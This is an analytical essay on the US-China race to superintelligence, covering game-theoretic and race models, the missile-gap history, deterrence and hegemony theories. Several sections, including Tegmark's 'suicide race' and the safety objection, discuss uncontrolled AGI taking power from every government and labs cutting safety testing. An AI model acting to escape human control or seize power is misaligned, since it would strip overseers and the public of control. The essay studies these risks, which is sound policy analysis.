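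The tables treat each country as a single player, but its leaders make the choice, and they may not rank the outcomes as its citizens would. Most Americans and most Chinese people would presumably prefer mutual restraint to the risks of a race. A president or general secretary who expects to control the winning system may see the concentration of power as a benefit, and company executives stand to make a lot of money from winning the race. For such people, racing alone might well be worth 12, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma even though the public is still in a trust dilemma.

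Leaders may also fear defeat more than disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than red. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was talking about using AI in military systems, not about superintelligence, but he treats moving too slowly as the greater risk, a ranking that Katzke and Futerman consider irrational.

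This objection most weakens Katzke and Futerman's hope that mutual understanding might be nearly enough to sustain a treaty. If leaders really prefer to win, the treaty also needs inspections that would catch violations and penalties that would hurt violators. Katzke and Futerman expect the fear of conflict to serve as the penalty, but that fear would not deter a leader who thought the other side would back down.

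### How talk of a race can fulfil itself

In a trust dilemma, a country's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, so a false belief that the rival is racing can start a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this point about AI in 2018, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, arguing that the language of a race was dangerous whether or not anyone was racing, because it could make cooperation look naive and encourage developers to neglect safety. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Amodei also warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create a "perfect storm" for safety catastrophes.

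In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe how seeking a lead might start a race. Each country's extra investment looks to the other like a sign of aggressive intent, and the other's response then looks like proof that the race was real all along. They also argue that the race metaphor is misleading, because AI has no finish line and knowledge leaks. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked. But o1's success showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, so OpenAI's faster progress helped them catch up. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

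Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. Stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have stayed in few hands for decades, because making them takes factories and practical experience that nobody can copy from a document. Anthropic's hopes for a long American lead rest mainly on chips, which are similarly hard to copy. AI that rapidly improved itself might also create a lasting lead, though Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down.

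Arbel and Tokson's reasoning partly conflicts with *The Manhattan Trap*, in which Katzke and Futerman assume that the winner gains a decisive advantage and conclude that pursuing it would be catastrophic. Arbel and Tokson think the winner gains rather little. The two objections cannot both fully apply, but together they leave defenders of a lead little room, because the lead must be large enough to be worth the risks without being so large that it terrifies China.

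Technology companies have done much to spread the idea of an AI race with China in Washington. *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how they did it. Liu summarised the study in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators worried about Facebook's use of personal data that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead.

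Defence contractors used the story to sell to the Pentagon. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Other firms used the story to oppose regulation. When California considered compulsory safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules.

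The study shows who profits from the race story, but the story could still be true. Companies also draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls because of China, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips to the world. Nor are companies the only source of the story. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature by He and Heeks, found that officials and policy commentators were driving much of it by treating AI as a matter of national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator at the same hearing on the need to beat China.

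Liu's article deserves some credit for candour. It lists the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, among the funders of the think tanks that shaped President Biden's chip controls, and discloses that the same foundation is Transformer's main funder.

Evidence that American talk has changed Chinese behaviour is thinner. Liu reports that when the AI Action Plan appeared in July 2025, a participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is one anecdote, but it describes the mechanism the critics have in mind. Rendall and colleagues say only that China might feel compelled to race if the narrative of a race becomes widely accepted.

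### The missile gap

The United States has raced before to overcome a lead that its rival did not have. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, far more than the United States. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would operate the American missiles, produced the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

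By September 1961 American intelligence had used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think the true figure was about four. The United States had been ahead all along, but Kennedy's administration went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev, now visibly behind, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference. Over the rest of the decade the Soviet Union overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had overseen the American build-up, said in 1967 that better information about Soviet plans would have let the United States build a smaller arsenal.

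Rendall and colleagues see an old pattern in today's AI lobbying, in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerate foreign threats. These exaggerations may be harder to correct for AI than they were for missiles. Satellites could settle the argument over missiles because missiles stand on launch pads, where they can be photographed. A photograph of a data centre gives some idea of its computing power but does not show what its models can do.

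The episode only partly supports the critics. Khrushchev was trying to use his supposed superiority to push the Western powers out of Berlin, so the Americans who wanted to stand firm had read his intentions correctly, even though they overestimated his missile force.

### The deterrence reply

Deterrence theorists answer that restraint by one side may hand the other the lead. The tables support them on this point, since in both games the country that restrains itself while the other races gets the worst result. Vice President Vance has warned that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, calls it essential to keep a "decisive lead" over Beijing (Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*).

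Those who doubt that rivals would keep an AI treaty have a good example in the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon ended America's offensive programme in 1969, and both superpowers signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, and Western governments did not learn its full size until around the end of the Cold War. A biological weapons laboratory is much easier to hide than a data centre, but the Soviet leaders cheated even on a treaty that most people thought was in everyone's interest.

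Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China both to accept restraint and to check on each other, rather than have the United States hold back alone. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what to do before such an agreement exists. A deterrence theorist would keep building in the meantime, to be safe if talks fail and to have something to bargain with. An arms controller fears that this will convince China that the talks are a trick.

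Critics argue that export controls, which Amodei prefers to acceleration, also feed the arms race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tighter American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. By May 2025, as The Cairo Review notes, China had retaliated with bans on exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and Huawei was trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain at home. A deterrence theorist can reply that Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, seven years before the first sweeping controls, and would have pursued it anyway. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Congress in 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and robotics than about AGI, which suggests that a race to AGI may still be avoidable.

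## The safety objection: a national race shortens timelines and weakens caution

Loss of control is one of three dangers in Katzke and Futerman's case against racing. Many safety researchers put it first, because if nobody can control superintelligence, a democracy gains little by building it before China does. In her Time article *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Katja Grace (2023) argued that a country can at least hope to win an ordinary arms race by building more weapons than its enemy, but that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

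### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* (2024) turns this thought against Amodei's entente strategy. Tegmark writes about AGI, which he defines as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. His argument runs:

1. The entente strategy tells democracies to scale up quickly, which in practice means racing to AGI.
2. If they race, China almost certainly will too.
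3. Both sides will then cut corners on safety to win.
4. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it.
5. AGI that nobody controls would take power from every government, including the one that built it.
6. Both sides therefore lose, whichever finishes first. Tegmark calls this a suicide race.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Tegmark recalled that ten years earlier, most researchers had thought a system like GPT-4 was decades away. Alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match what people want, had proved harder than many expected. Most of the work consisted of training language models not to say harmful things, which he compared to teaching a committed Nazi to keep his views to himself. AI companies also spent far less on alignment than on making their models more capable. Tegmark pointed out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that machines smarter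 than people could take over, but expect to keep control.

He wanted countries to develop "tool AI" instead of AGI. Tool AI is AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards. Before building AGI, they would have to show that they could control it, and regulators would set a numerical limit on the risk, as they do for nuclear reactors. He thought the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, as both did for medicines and aircraft, and would then have reason to press other countries to follow.

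In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans polled by the institute thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that the United States would give China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone. Some opponents of the race have since dropped the premise about control and argue instead from the danger of a Chinese attack, which Katzke and Futerman also stress.

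### What Tegmark's readers answered

Tegmark posted his essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and some of the strongest objections to it are in the comments.

One reader asked whether there was any reason to think China would hold back if the West did. Tegmark answered that China would do so out of self-interest, without needing a treaty, because the Chinese Communist Party, like Washington, doesn't want a domestic company to build something that overthrows it. He thought leaders on both sides had not yet understood this. Another reader doubted his answer, since leaders might fear defeat more than disaster and could impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly building AGI for the army.

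A third reader observed that if Washington is confident China will race anyway, racing may be its best choice even when loss of control is likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result formally. A disaster that harms every player equally cancels out when each decides whether to wait, leaving only the fear that a rival will get there first. Tegmark's reasoning can therefore be reversed, because if superintelligence is equally dangerous whoever builds it, the danger gives neither country a reason to let the other go first.

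The safety objection works only if racing makes disaster more likely, and how much more likely depends on how bad a disaster is compared with losing. Suppose Washington values a safe American superintelligence at 1, a safe Chinese one at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. If the United States holds back, China builds superintelligence with a 30 per cent chance of disaster, so holding back is worth 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. If the United States is sure to win a race, it does better by racing unless the chance of disaster rises above 65 per cent. But if Washington regards a disaster as much worse than a Chinese victory and values it at −5, racing is a mistake even if it raises the chance of disaster only from 30 to 36 per cent.

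A commenter, Noosphere89, thought the real disagreement was about which catastrophe is more likely. He guessed that Amodei puts the chance of an AI disaster at 5 to 25 per cent and the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75 per cent. Tegmark replied that even someone with those fears should not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He argued that both countries could keep improving AI they can control, and that nuclear deterrence would continue to protect each from the other.

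Several readers disputed the claim that nobody has such a plan. One, who works on alignment full-time, expected the first AGI to be a language model surrounded by other software. He argued that its designers could make it review the likely consequences before any major action and keep reminding it of its instructions. He concluded that AGI was "not clearly a suicide race", but added that having a plan that might work did not justify rushing.

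Another reader made the more worrying point that warnings would not discourage the many developers who think they can build a dangerous system in a sealed laboratory, study it and decide later whether to release it. The more dangerous they believed the technology to be, the more they would want their own copy to study before an enemy had one.

Tegmark's proposal that governments build only tool AI is also unclear about which systems qualify. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control. A program that predicts protein shapes clearly meets that definition, but a general assistant that runs someone's affairs might not, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build one.

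### The trade-off between safety and speed

Tegmark asserts that racers will cut corners. An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives a simple mathematical model of how and when this happens. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
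| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | A team's capability, which chance assigns | 0 to μ |
| μ | How much capability matters compared with risk-taking | Above 0 |
| s | The precautions a team chooses | 0 (none) to 1 (complete) |
| e | Enmity between teams | 0 to 1 |
| Δ | The leader's margin in capability over the second team | 0 to μ |

A team's score is its capability minus its caution, c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and it succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Teams therefore don't mind who wins when e is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e is 1.

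Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team has to make up the whole margin Δ by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must fall just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore gives up the chase as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to:

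s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its margin and e is enmity. If Δ is at least as large as e, it chooses complete safety. Its caution therefore increases with its margin and decreases with enmity.

With an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a margin of 0.1 chooses a safety level of s = 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If it chose s = 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and would prefer that to the expected payoff of 0.25 from letting the leader win. A leader with a margin of 0.4 can choose s = 0.8, which lowers the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. Once its margin reaches 0.5, it can take every precaution and still win.

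So far the model supports Anthropic's safety case for a wide lead. But the model doesn't measure time in months or years, so it cannot show whether the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for would count as a large margin. It also assumes that a team can achieve complete safety (s = 1) by going slower, which contradicts Tegmark's fourth premise. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, even a leader with an enormous margin cannot choose s = 1.

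### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. The effect of information is less obvious. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with enmity at its maximum of 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
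| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Unlike a team that knows nothing about capabilities, a leader that sees a rival just behind it can tell whether cutting corners would change the result. But more information does not always make a race more dangerous. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

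Later models cast more doubt on the idea that ignorance is safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public information about capabilities is usually less dangerous than private information. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning, which is how Aschenbrenner describes the race to superintelligence.

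In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), secrecy is harmful because it hides cheating. Two firms develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If each can see what the other is doing, both may keep to a safe pace, because each knows that if it speeds up, its rival will too. If firms can hide new models until release, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different result mainly because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to one another.

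Openness can backfire even among players who react to their rivals. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms in this position. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster. Learning sooner generally helps, but if the firms only partly trust each other, it can also tempt each to keep going until it sees the other stop.

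Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees with the 2013 model that the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of laboratories. In his main example, the risk is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. He took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the upward pattern is a result of his model. That pattern depends partly on his assumption that a laboratory bears a smaller share of the danger it creates as the number of laboratories grows.

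Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its technical discoveries immediately, the race would disappear, because nobody could get ahead. Under a lead-then-share strategy, the coalition instead keeps its discoveries to itself until it has won, and only then offers others the benefits. But Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, and the strategy's supporters want above all to keep the discoveries from them.

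### Having a lead and trying to get one

*Racing to the Precipice* assigns the lead by chance, but a real country has to work for its lead, and that work can change the other variables in the formula. Suppose the United States starts with a margin of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, which gives a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A national campaign raises its margin to 0.6 but frightens China, which doubles enmity to 1. Safety falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster doubles to 40 per cent even though the lead has grown by half. Such a campaign makes the race safer only if it increases the margin by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

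The campaign may not widen the lead. If China responds with its own crash programme or copies what the Americans learn, the lead will shrink and the two countries will become more hostile.

A believable promise to share would lower enmity, since competitors who expect a good share have less to fear from losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study companies that agree to share exceptional profits. Amodei's plan for military superiority would raise enmity again.

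Other models give more weight to the choices of the country in second place. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state will use a powerful technology before learning how to make it safe. In their model, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not take that risk until it has caught up. A very hostile laggard that is close behind cuts corners on safety to try to get ahead. The shared danger can therefore fall if this laggard catches up, so a lead too small to discourage it may be worse than no lead.

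Some evidence from human behaviour also supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a game in which they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Their choices depended on their position in the race and on earlier events in the game. Once these factors were taken into account, their measured appetite for risk did not predict who would choose unsafe development. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and a game is a poor model of how governments make decisions, but it suggests that a country might behave recklessly because it is behind, regardless of its leaders' usual appetite for risk.

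In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states are nearly level and do not fear loss of control enough, both race. If one is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other races on in the hope of overtaking it. If both fear loss of control enough, each pauses in its own interest, as Tegmark predicts. The risk of disaster affects each state's choice because pausing makes its own AI safer, whereas in *Strategic Preemption* that risk cancels out. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause.

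*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a leading firm may pause until its rival or safety research catches up, roughly as Amodei and Aschenbrenner imagine, but only if safety research is not too far behind. If the gap is large, the leader loses too much by waiting and races on despite the danger. This is the most awkward result for defenders of a lead, because it means the leader is least likely to use its lead for caution in the situation Tegmark fears, where AI has advanced far beyond anyone's ability to control it.

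### Time, testing and regulation

A race can make AI more dangerous by speeding up its development, by reducing the testing it gets, or by making governments unwilling to regulate it. Each problem needs its own remedy, and a lead-then-share strategy affects some more than others.

A programme like the one the USCC proposed would add public money to what companies already spend. More money and computing power bring advanced AI sooner, which leaves safety research fewer months to produce results. In Gan's model, what researchers learn in one extra year cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. His three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule designed to serve their joint interests, they take 69 months, and the chance of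 catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent.

In Gan's main example, most of that hurry comes from companies competing for customers. If being first brought no commercial reward, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent even without a common rule. The model includes no governments, so a defender of the entente can fairly say that American companies would race one another even if China did not exist. Amodei's preference for export controls over acceleration is also a partial answer to the safety objection.

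A race reduces safety testing even if nobody spends more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a competitor's announcement pushes developers to respond with their own releases, often after cutting short planned safety evaluations. If one company tests less, the others have to do the same or fall behind, so all of them end up less careful than they would like and none gains an advantage. OpenAI foresaw this in its Charter, where it worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

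Compulsory safety work helps less than one might expect if developers can still go faster. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every laboratory spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent only cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, because the laboratories move all the rest into research. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Applying his results to the accord, Gan concludes that its audits could reduce risk without slowing the race.

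Fear of losing to China also makes regulation harder to pass. Rendall and colleagues count the Trump administration among those who oppose AI rules for this reason. They add that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, which both need.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety regulation would reduce the American lead only slightly. It considers rules like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies and test for catastrophic abilities. The tests might cost $25 million, compared with $25 billion or more to train a next-generation model. People at AI companies suggested that the total, including staff time and delay, would be about 1 per cent of training costs. Stricter rules now under discussion might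 add another 1 per cent. The United States has about ten times China's computing power, so even with both sets of rules its best model could be about 9.8 times as large as China's. By contrast, the essay says, letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage to about double, yet some of the loudest opponents of safety rules support those sales. Safety rules might even protect the lead, since they require companies to secure their model weights against theft.

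The calculation works for mild rules, but those would not slow anyone down much. The essay equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. Gan's common rule would delay the most powerful AI by more than four years, so the United States could not adopt it alone and stay ahead. He also calculates the best common rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months, which a country with a one-year lead might just be able to adopt alone without falling behind. That rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent.

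## The realist and critical objection: hegemony described as benevolence

Scholars of international relations raise an older objection, about what a state does with a powerful technology it controls. Unlike the safety objection, it would keep most of its force if researchers learned to control superintelligence. Realists and critical theorists both distrust the promise to share, but from opposite premises. Realists think strong states serve themselves whatever values they profess, so they expect other states to see through the promise and resist. Critical theorists think a leading state can win the others' acceptance by presenting its own interest as everyone's, so they expect many outsiders to believe the promise.

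### The benevolent leader in theory

The economist Charles Kindleberger, who had helped to prepare the Marshall Plan, asked why the depression that began in 1929 was so deep and long. His 1973 answer, as Cohen (2008) recounts in *A Really Big Question*, was that Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. Some country had to keep its market open to imports, keep lending abroad in bad times and supply cash in a crisis. Kindleberger saw stability as a public good, meaning that countries benefit whether or not they help to pay for it, and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Small countries therefore wait for someone else to pay. He concluded that the world economy needs a single stabiliser willing to carry more than its share of the cost.

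In *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy*, Kristol and Kagan (1996) made American dominance, which they called "benevolent global hegemony", a goal in itself. They wanted to add $60 billion to $80 billion a year to a defence budget of about $260 billion, so that rivals would see no point in competing. They argued that most major powers preferred American leadership to the alternatives, and that America's moral goals and national interests were "almost always in harmony".

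The political scientist John Ikenberry argues that a state that has just won a great war can dominate the others, withdraw, or build an order they will accept. In his account, the United States chose the third option after 1945 and partly limited its own power. It worked through alliances and institutions in which weaker states had a voice, and passed up some chances to exploit them. In return, it got an order that could outlast the peak of its power. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry used the binding effect of these institutions to explain why America's alliances did not weaken after the Soviet collapse, though many realists had expected them to.

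Amodei's entente is closest to Kristol and Kagan's programme, since he wants the entente to gain military superiority and expects most countries to eventually accept it. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", with its central organisation and shared rules, draws more on Ikenberry's thinking.

### Who gets the gains from order

Kindleberger's argument applies only partly to AI. Work that prevents an AI catastrophe benefits every country, including those that pay nothing, so funding it may well require a rich leader. Access to chips and models is different because the owner can withhold it. Amodei's offer of access works as an incentive only if the coalition withholds it from countries that stay out.

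Even where order is a public good, the leader need not be generous. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes a benevolent leader, who uses its own resources to provide order, from a coercive one, who makes others contribute. A coercive leader can leave everyone better off than they would be without order and still keep most of the gains.

Suppose a government outside Amodei's coalition values membership at 10 and life outside at 4. It will accept terms that reduce the value of membership by up to 6. If the coalition then denies it chips and recruits its neighbours, the value of life outside falls to 1, and the government will accept terms that reduce the value of membership by up to 9. It joins voluntarily and is better off than it would be outside, but it may end up with little more than 1, when it had 4 before the coalition acted.

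Snidal also doubted that order needs a single leader. Suppose order costs 12 and is worth 3.5 to each of four middling states. None would pay for it alone, and three would not pay for it together, because their shares would be 4 each. But all four can pay 3 each, and none can free-ride, because the arrangement would collapse if any of them stopped paying. Snidal concluded that the decline of a dominant state may increase the total benefits and distribute them more fairly. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought his reasoning flawed, but their own model supported the conclusion that cooperation can survive such a decline. The single-leader theory also fits the historical record only partly. According to Cohen, Stephen Krasner, one of its founders, could explain only half of the six periods of trade he examined.

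The American record after 1945 does not look like plain exploitation. The United States produced a third of the world's output in 1950 and less than a quarter in 1975, as its allies recovered from the war and grew faster than it did. But Webb and Krasner (1989) note in *Hegemonic stability theory* that Washington let Western Europe and Japan depart from free trade to keep them in its sphere of influence, a motive realists would recognise. If rivalry with the Soviet Union prompted that generosity, an entente that overcame China would remove one of its own reasons to share. Amodei's offer is most believable while the contest lasts, because the coalition needs other countries' support during it.

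### Realism: good intentions reassure nobody

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the prominent realist John Mearsheimer argues that the uncertainty that produces the security dilemma also drives each great power to become as strong as it can. He says American leaders talk of principle in public and of power in private. If he is right, a democracy that gained superintelligence would behave much like any other state that gained it, and Amodei's expectation that a country far ahead can safely be magnanimous would be wishful thinking.

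In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), published soon after the Soviet Union fell, Christopher Layne argued that other states balance against a dominant power even if it is benevolent, because its next government may not be. He cited Louis XIV's France and nineteenth-century Britain, which both lost their dominance as new great powers rose. He expected American dominance to give way by about 2010. China did rise, but it took longer to become a serious challenger. Layne also expected Germany and Japan to rise, but they stayed under American protection, which counts against the claim that benevolence makes no difference.

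Kagan and Kristol, in *The Present Danger*, accept part of Layne's diagnosis. They trace foreign resentment to American power itself rather than to arrogance, and think a more modest foreign policy would not end it. But they consider dominance worth the resentment. If they and Layne are right, generous sharing would not stop other countries from wanting AI that Washington cannot switch off. Rhodium Group expects middle powers to build systems outside the rivalry between the United States and China, which would be a milder form of resistance than an opposing alliance.

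Mearsheimer thinks that oceans make it almost impossible for one state to dominate the world, unless it achieves a nuclear superiority that its rivals cannot counter. A decisive advantage in AI would be another such exception. Other states could not balance against the leader once it had that advantage, so they would have to act before it did. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a lead in models would be so decisive, because drones also require factories, minerals, energy and organised military units, which a better model does not provide. If he is right, an American lead would be less threatening to other states, but also less valuable to Americans.

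Opponents of an AI race cannot count on realists for support. Mearsheimer expects China to seek dominance in Asia whatever the United States does, and in 2021 he criticised Washington for helping China grow rich. A government that followed his reasoning might well secure its chips, block China's and build up its own AI, as Amodei proposes, without taking the promise to share seriously. Layne would rather see the United States give up its dominance and let other states maintain the balance of power. Both have reason to distrust the promise to share, but only Layne's advice weighs against seeking the lead. The defence of a democratic lead also relies on Mearsheimer's premise that China will compete regardless, which can be tested against evidence about Chinese policy.

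### Critical theory: how a leader wins consent

The British historian E. H. Carr usually counts as a realist, but in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) he described the mechanism that interests critical theorists. British statesmen of the previous century had sincerely believed that free trade was good for everyone, and Britain, with the most advanced industry, had the most to gain from it. Carr used the term "harmony of interests" for the belief that each party's true interest coincides with everybody else's, and thought that privileged groups used this belief to justify their position. They can do this without lying, so Carr's argument would apply to Amodei even if every word of his essays were sincere.

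Kristol and Kagan's claim about moral goals and national interests is nearly the same as the doctrine Carr attacked. In *The Present Danger*, published in The National Interest, they write that the norms Americans call international really reflect American and West European principles. They regard this as a reason to preserve American hegemony, since China and Russia would write different norms. A critic could quote the same sentence as an admission that American and West European principles are being presented as international ones.

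The Italian communist Antonio Gramsci, writing in Mussolini's prisons, wanted to explain why capitalism had survived in Western Europe when revolution had succeeded in Russia. Part of his answer was that a ruling class lasts longer when it leads as well as coerces. It makes real sacrifices to win over other groups, but none that touch the basis of its own power. In 1983 the Canadian scholar Robert Cox applied this to world politics. He argued that international institutions spread the rules that suit the leading state and make those rules look legitimate. They also draw in the elites of poorer countries and absorb ideas that might have threatened the order.

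On Gramsci's account, sharing is part of how hegemony works, so it is not evidence against hegemony. A coalition could, with good intentions, provide cheap cancer drugs and good tutoring in every language while keeping the chips and the model weights. O'Keefe prefers benefits that the coalition can withdraw, and Amodei prefers renting out models. This is roughly the division between sharing and keeping that Gramsci would expect, though both also have safety reasons for it.

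Critical theory is hard to refute because critics can treat both coercion and sharing by a leader as evidence for it. Gramsci's distinction between making concessions and giving up the basis of power suggests a fairer test. If the coalition gave other countries binding votes on its standards, or helped them build their own chip factories, it would be giving up part of that basis. Critics who still called this hegemony would need to explain what wouldn't count as hegemony.

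Lanoszka (2011) argues in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* that when one state is far stronger than another, outsiders can seldom tell whether the weaker one agreed freely. He would instead ask whether the leader supervises other states' policy choices and decides their standing, which it can do without making a threat. The Quincy Institute's *Robert Kagan's Selective Memory* (2022) criticizes talk of willing followers more bluntly. Kagan had described American hegemony as involving no domination, and his critic thought "hegemony" was merely his polite word for empire. The Cato Institute similarly objects that nostalgia for a "liberal order" after 1945 leaves out the violence and coercion that helped make it.

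### The terms of membership

Lanoszka's questions about supervision and standing apply to Amodei's programme of June 2026. Amodei leaves open who decides which countries qualify, and the United States would lead the coalition even though it does not yet meet all the coalition's standards. Alliances of democracies have made exceptions to their own standards before. NATO's founding treaty in 1949 invoked democracy and individual liberty, but one of the founders was Portugal, then a dictatorship with useful bases in the Azores. A coalition that needed money or sites for data centres might admit the Gulf monarchies for similar reasons.

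Other members would adopt rules that an American had drafted with American politics in mind. Many people elsewhere would welcome limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons but might still want a say in the wording. The AI Now Institute's *China in Global Tech Discourse* objects that talk of a "values war" between China and the United States implies that everyone else has no values and is waiting to receive some. O'Keefe does better here because he wants the likely recipients to lead in drafting the commitments on sharing. Developing countries themselves object to more than the drafting.

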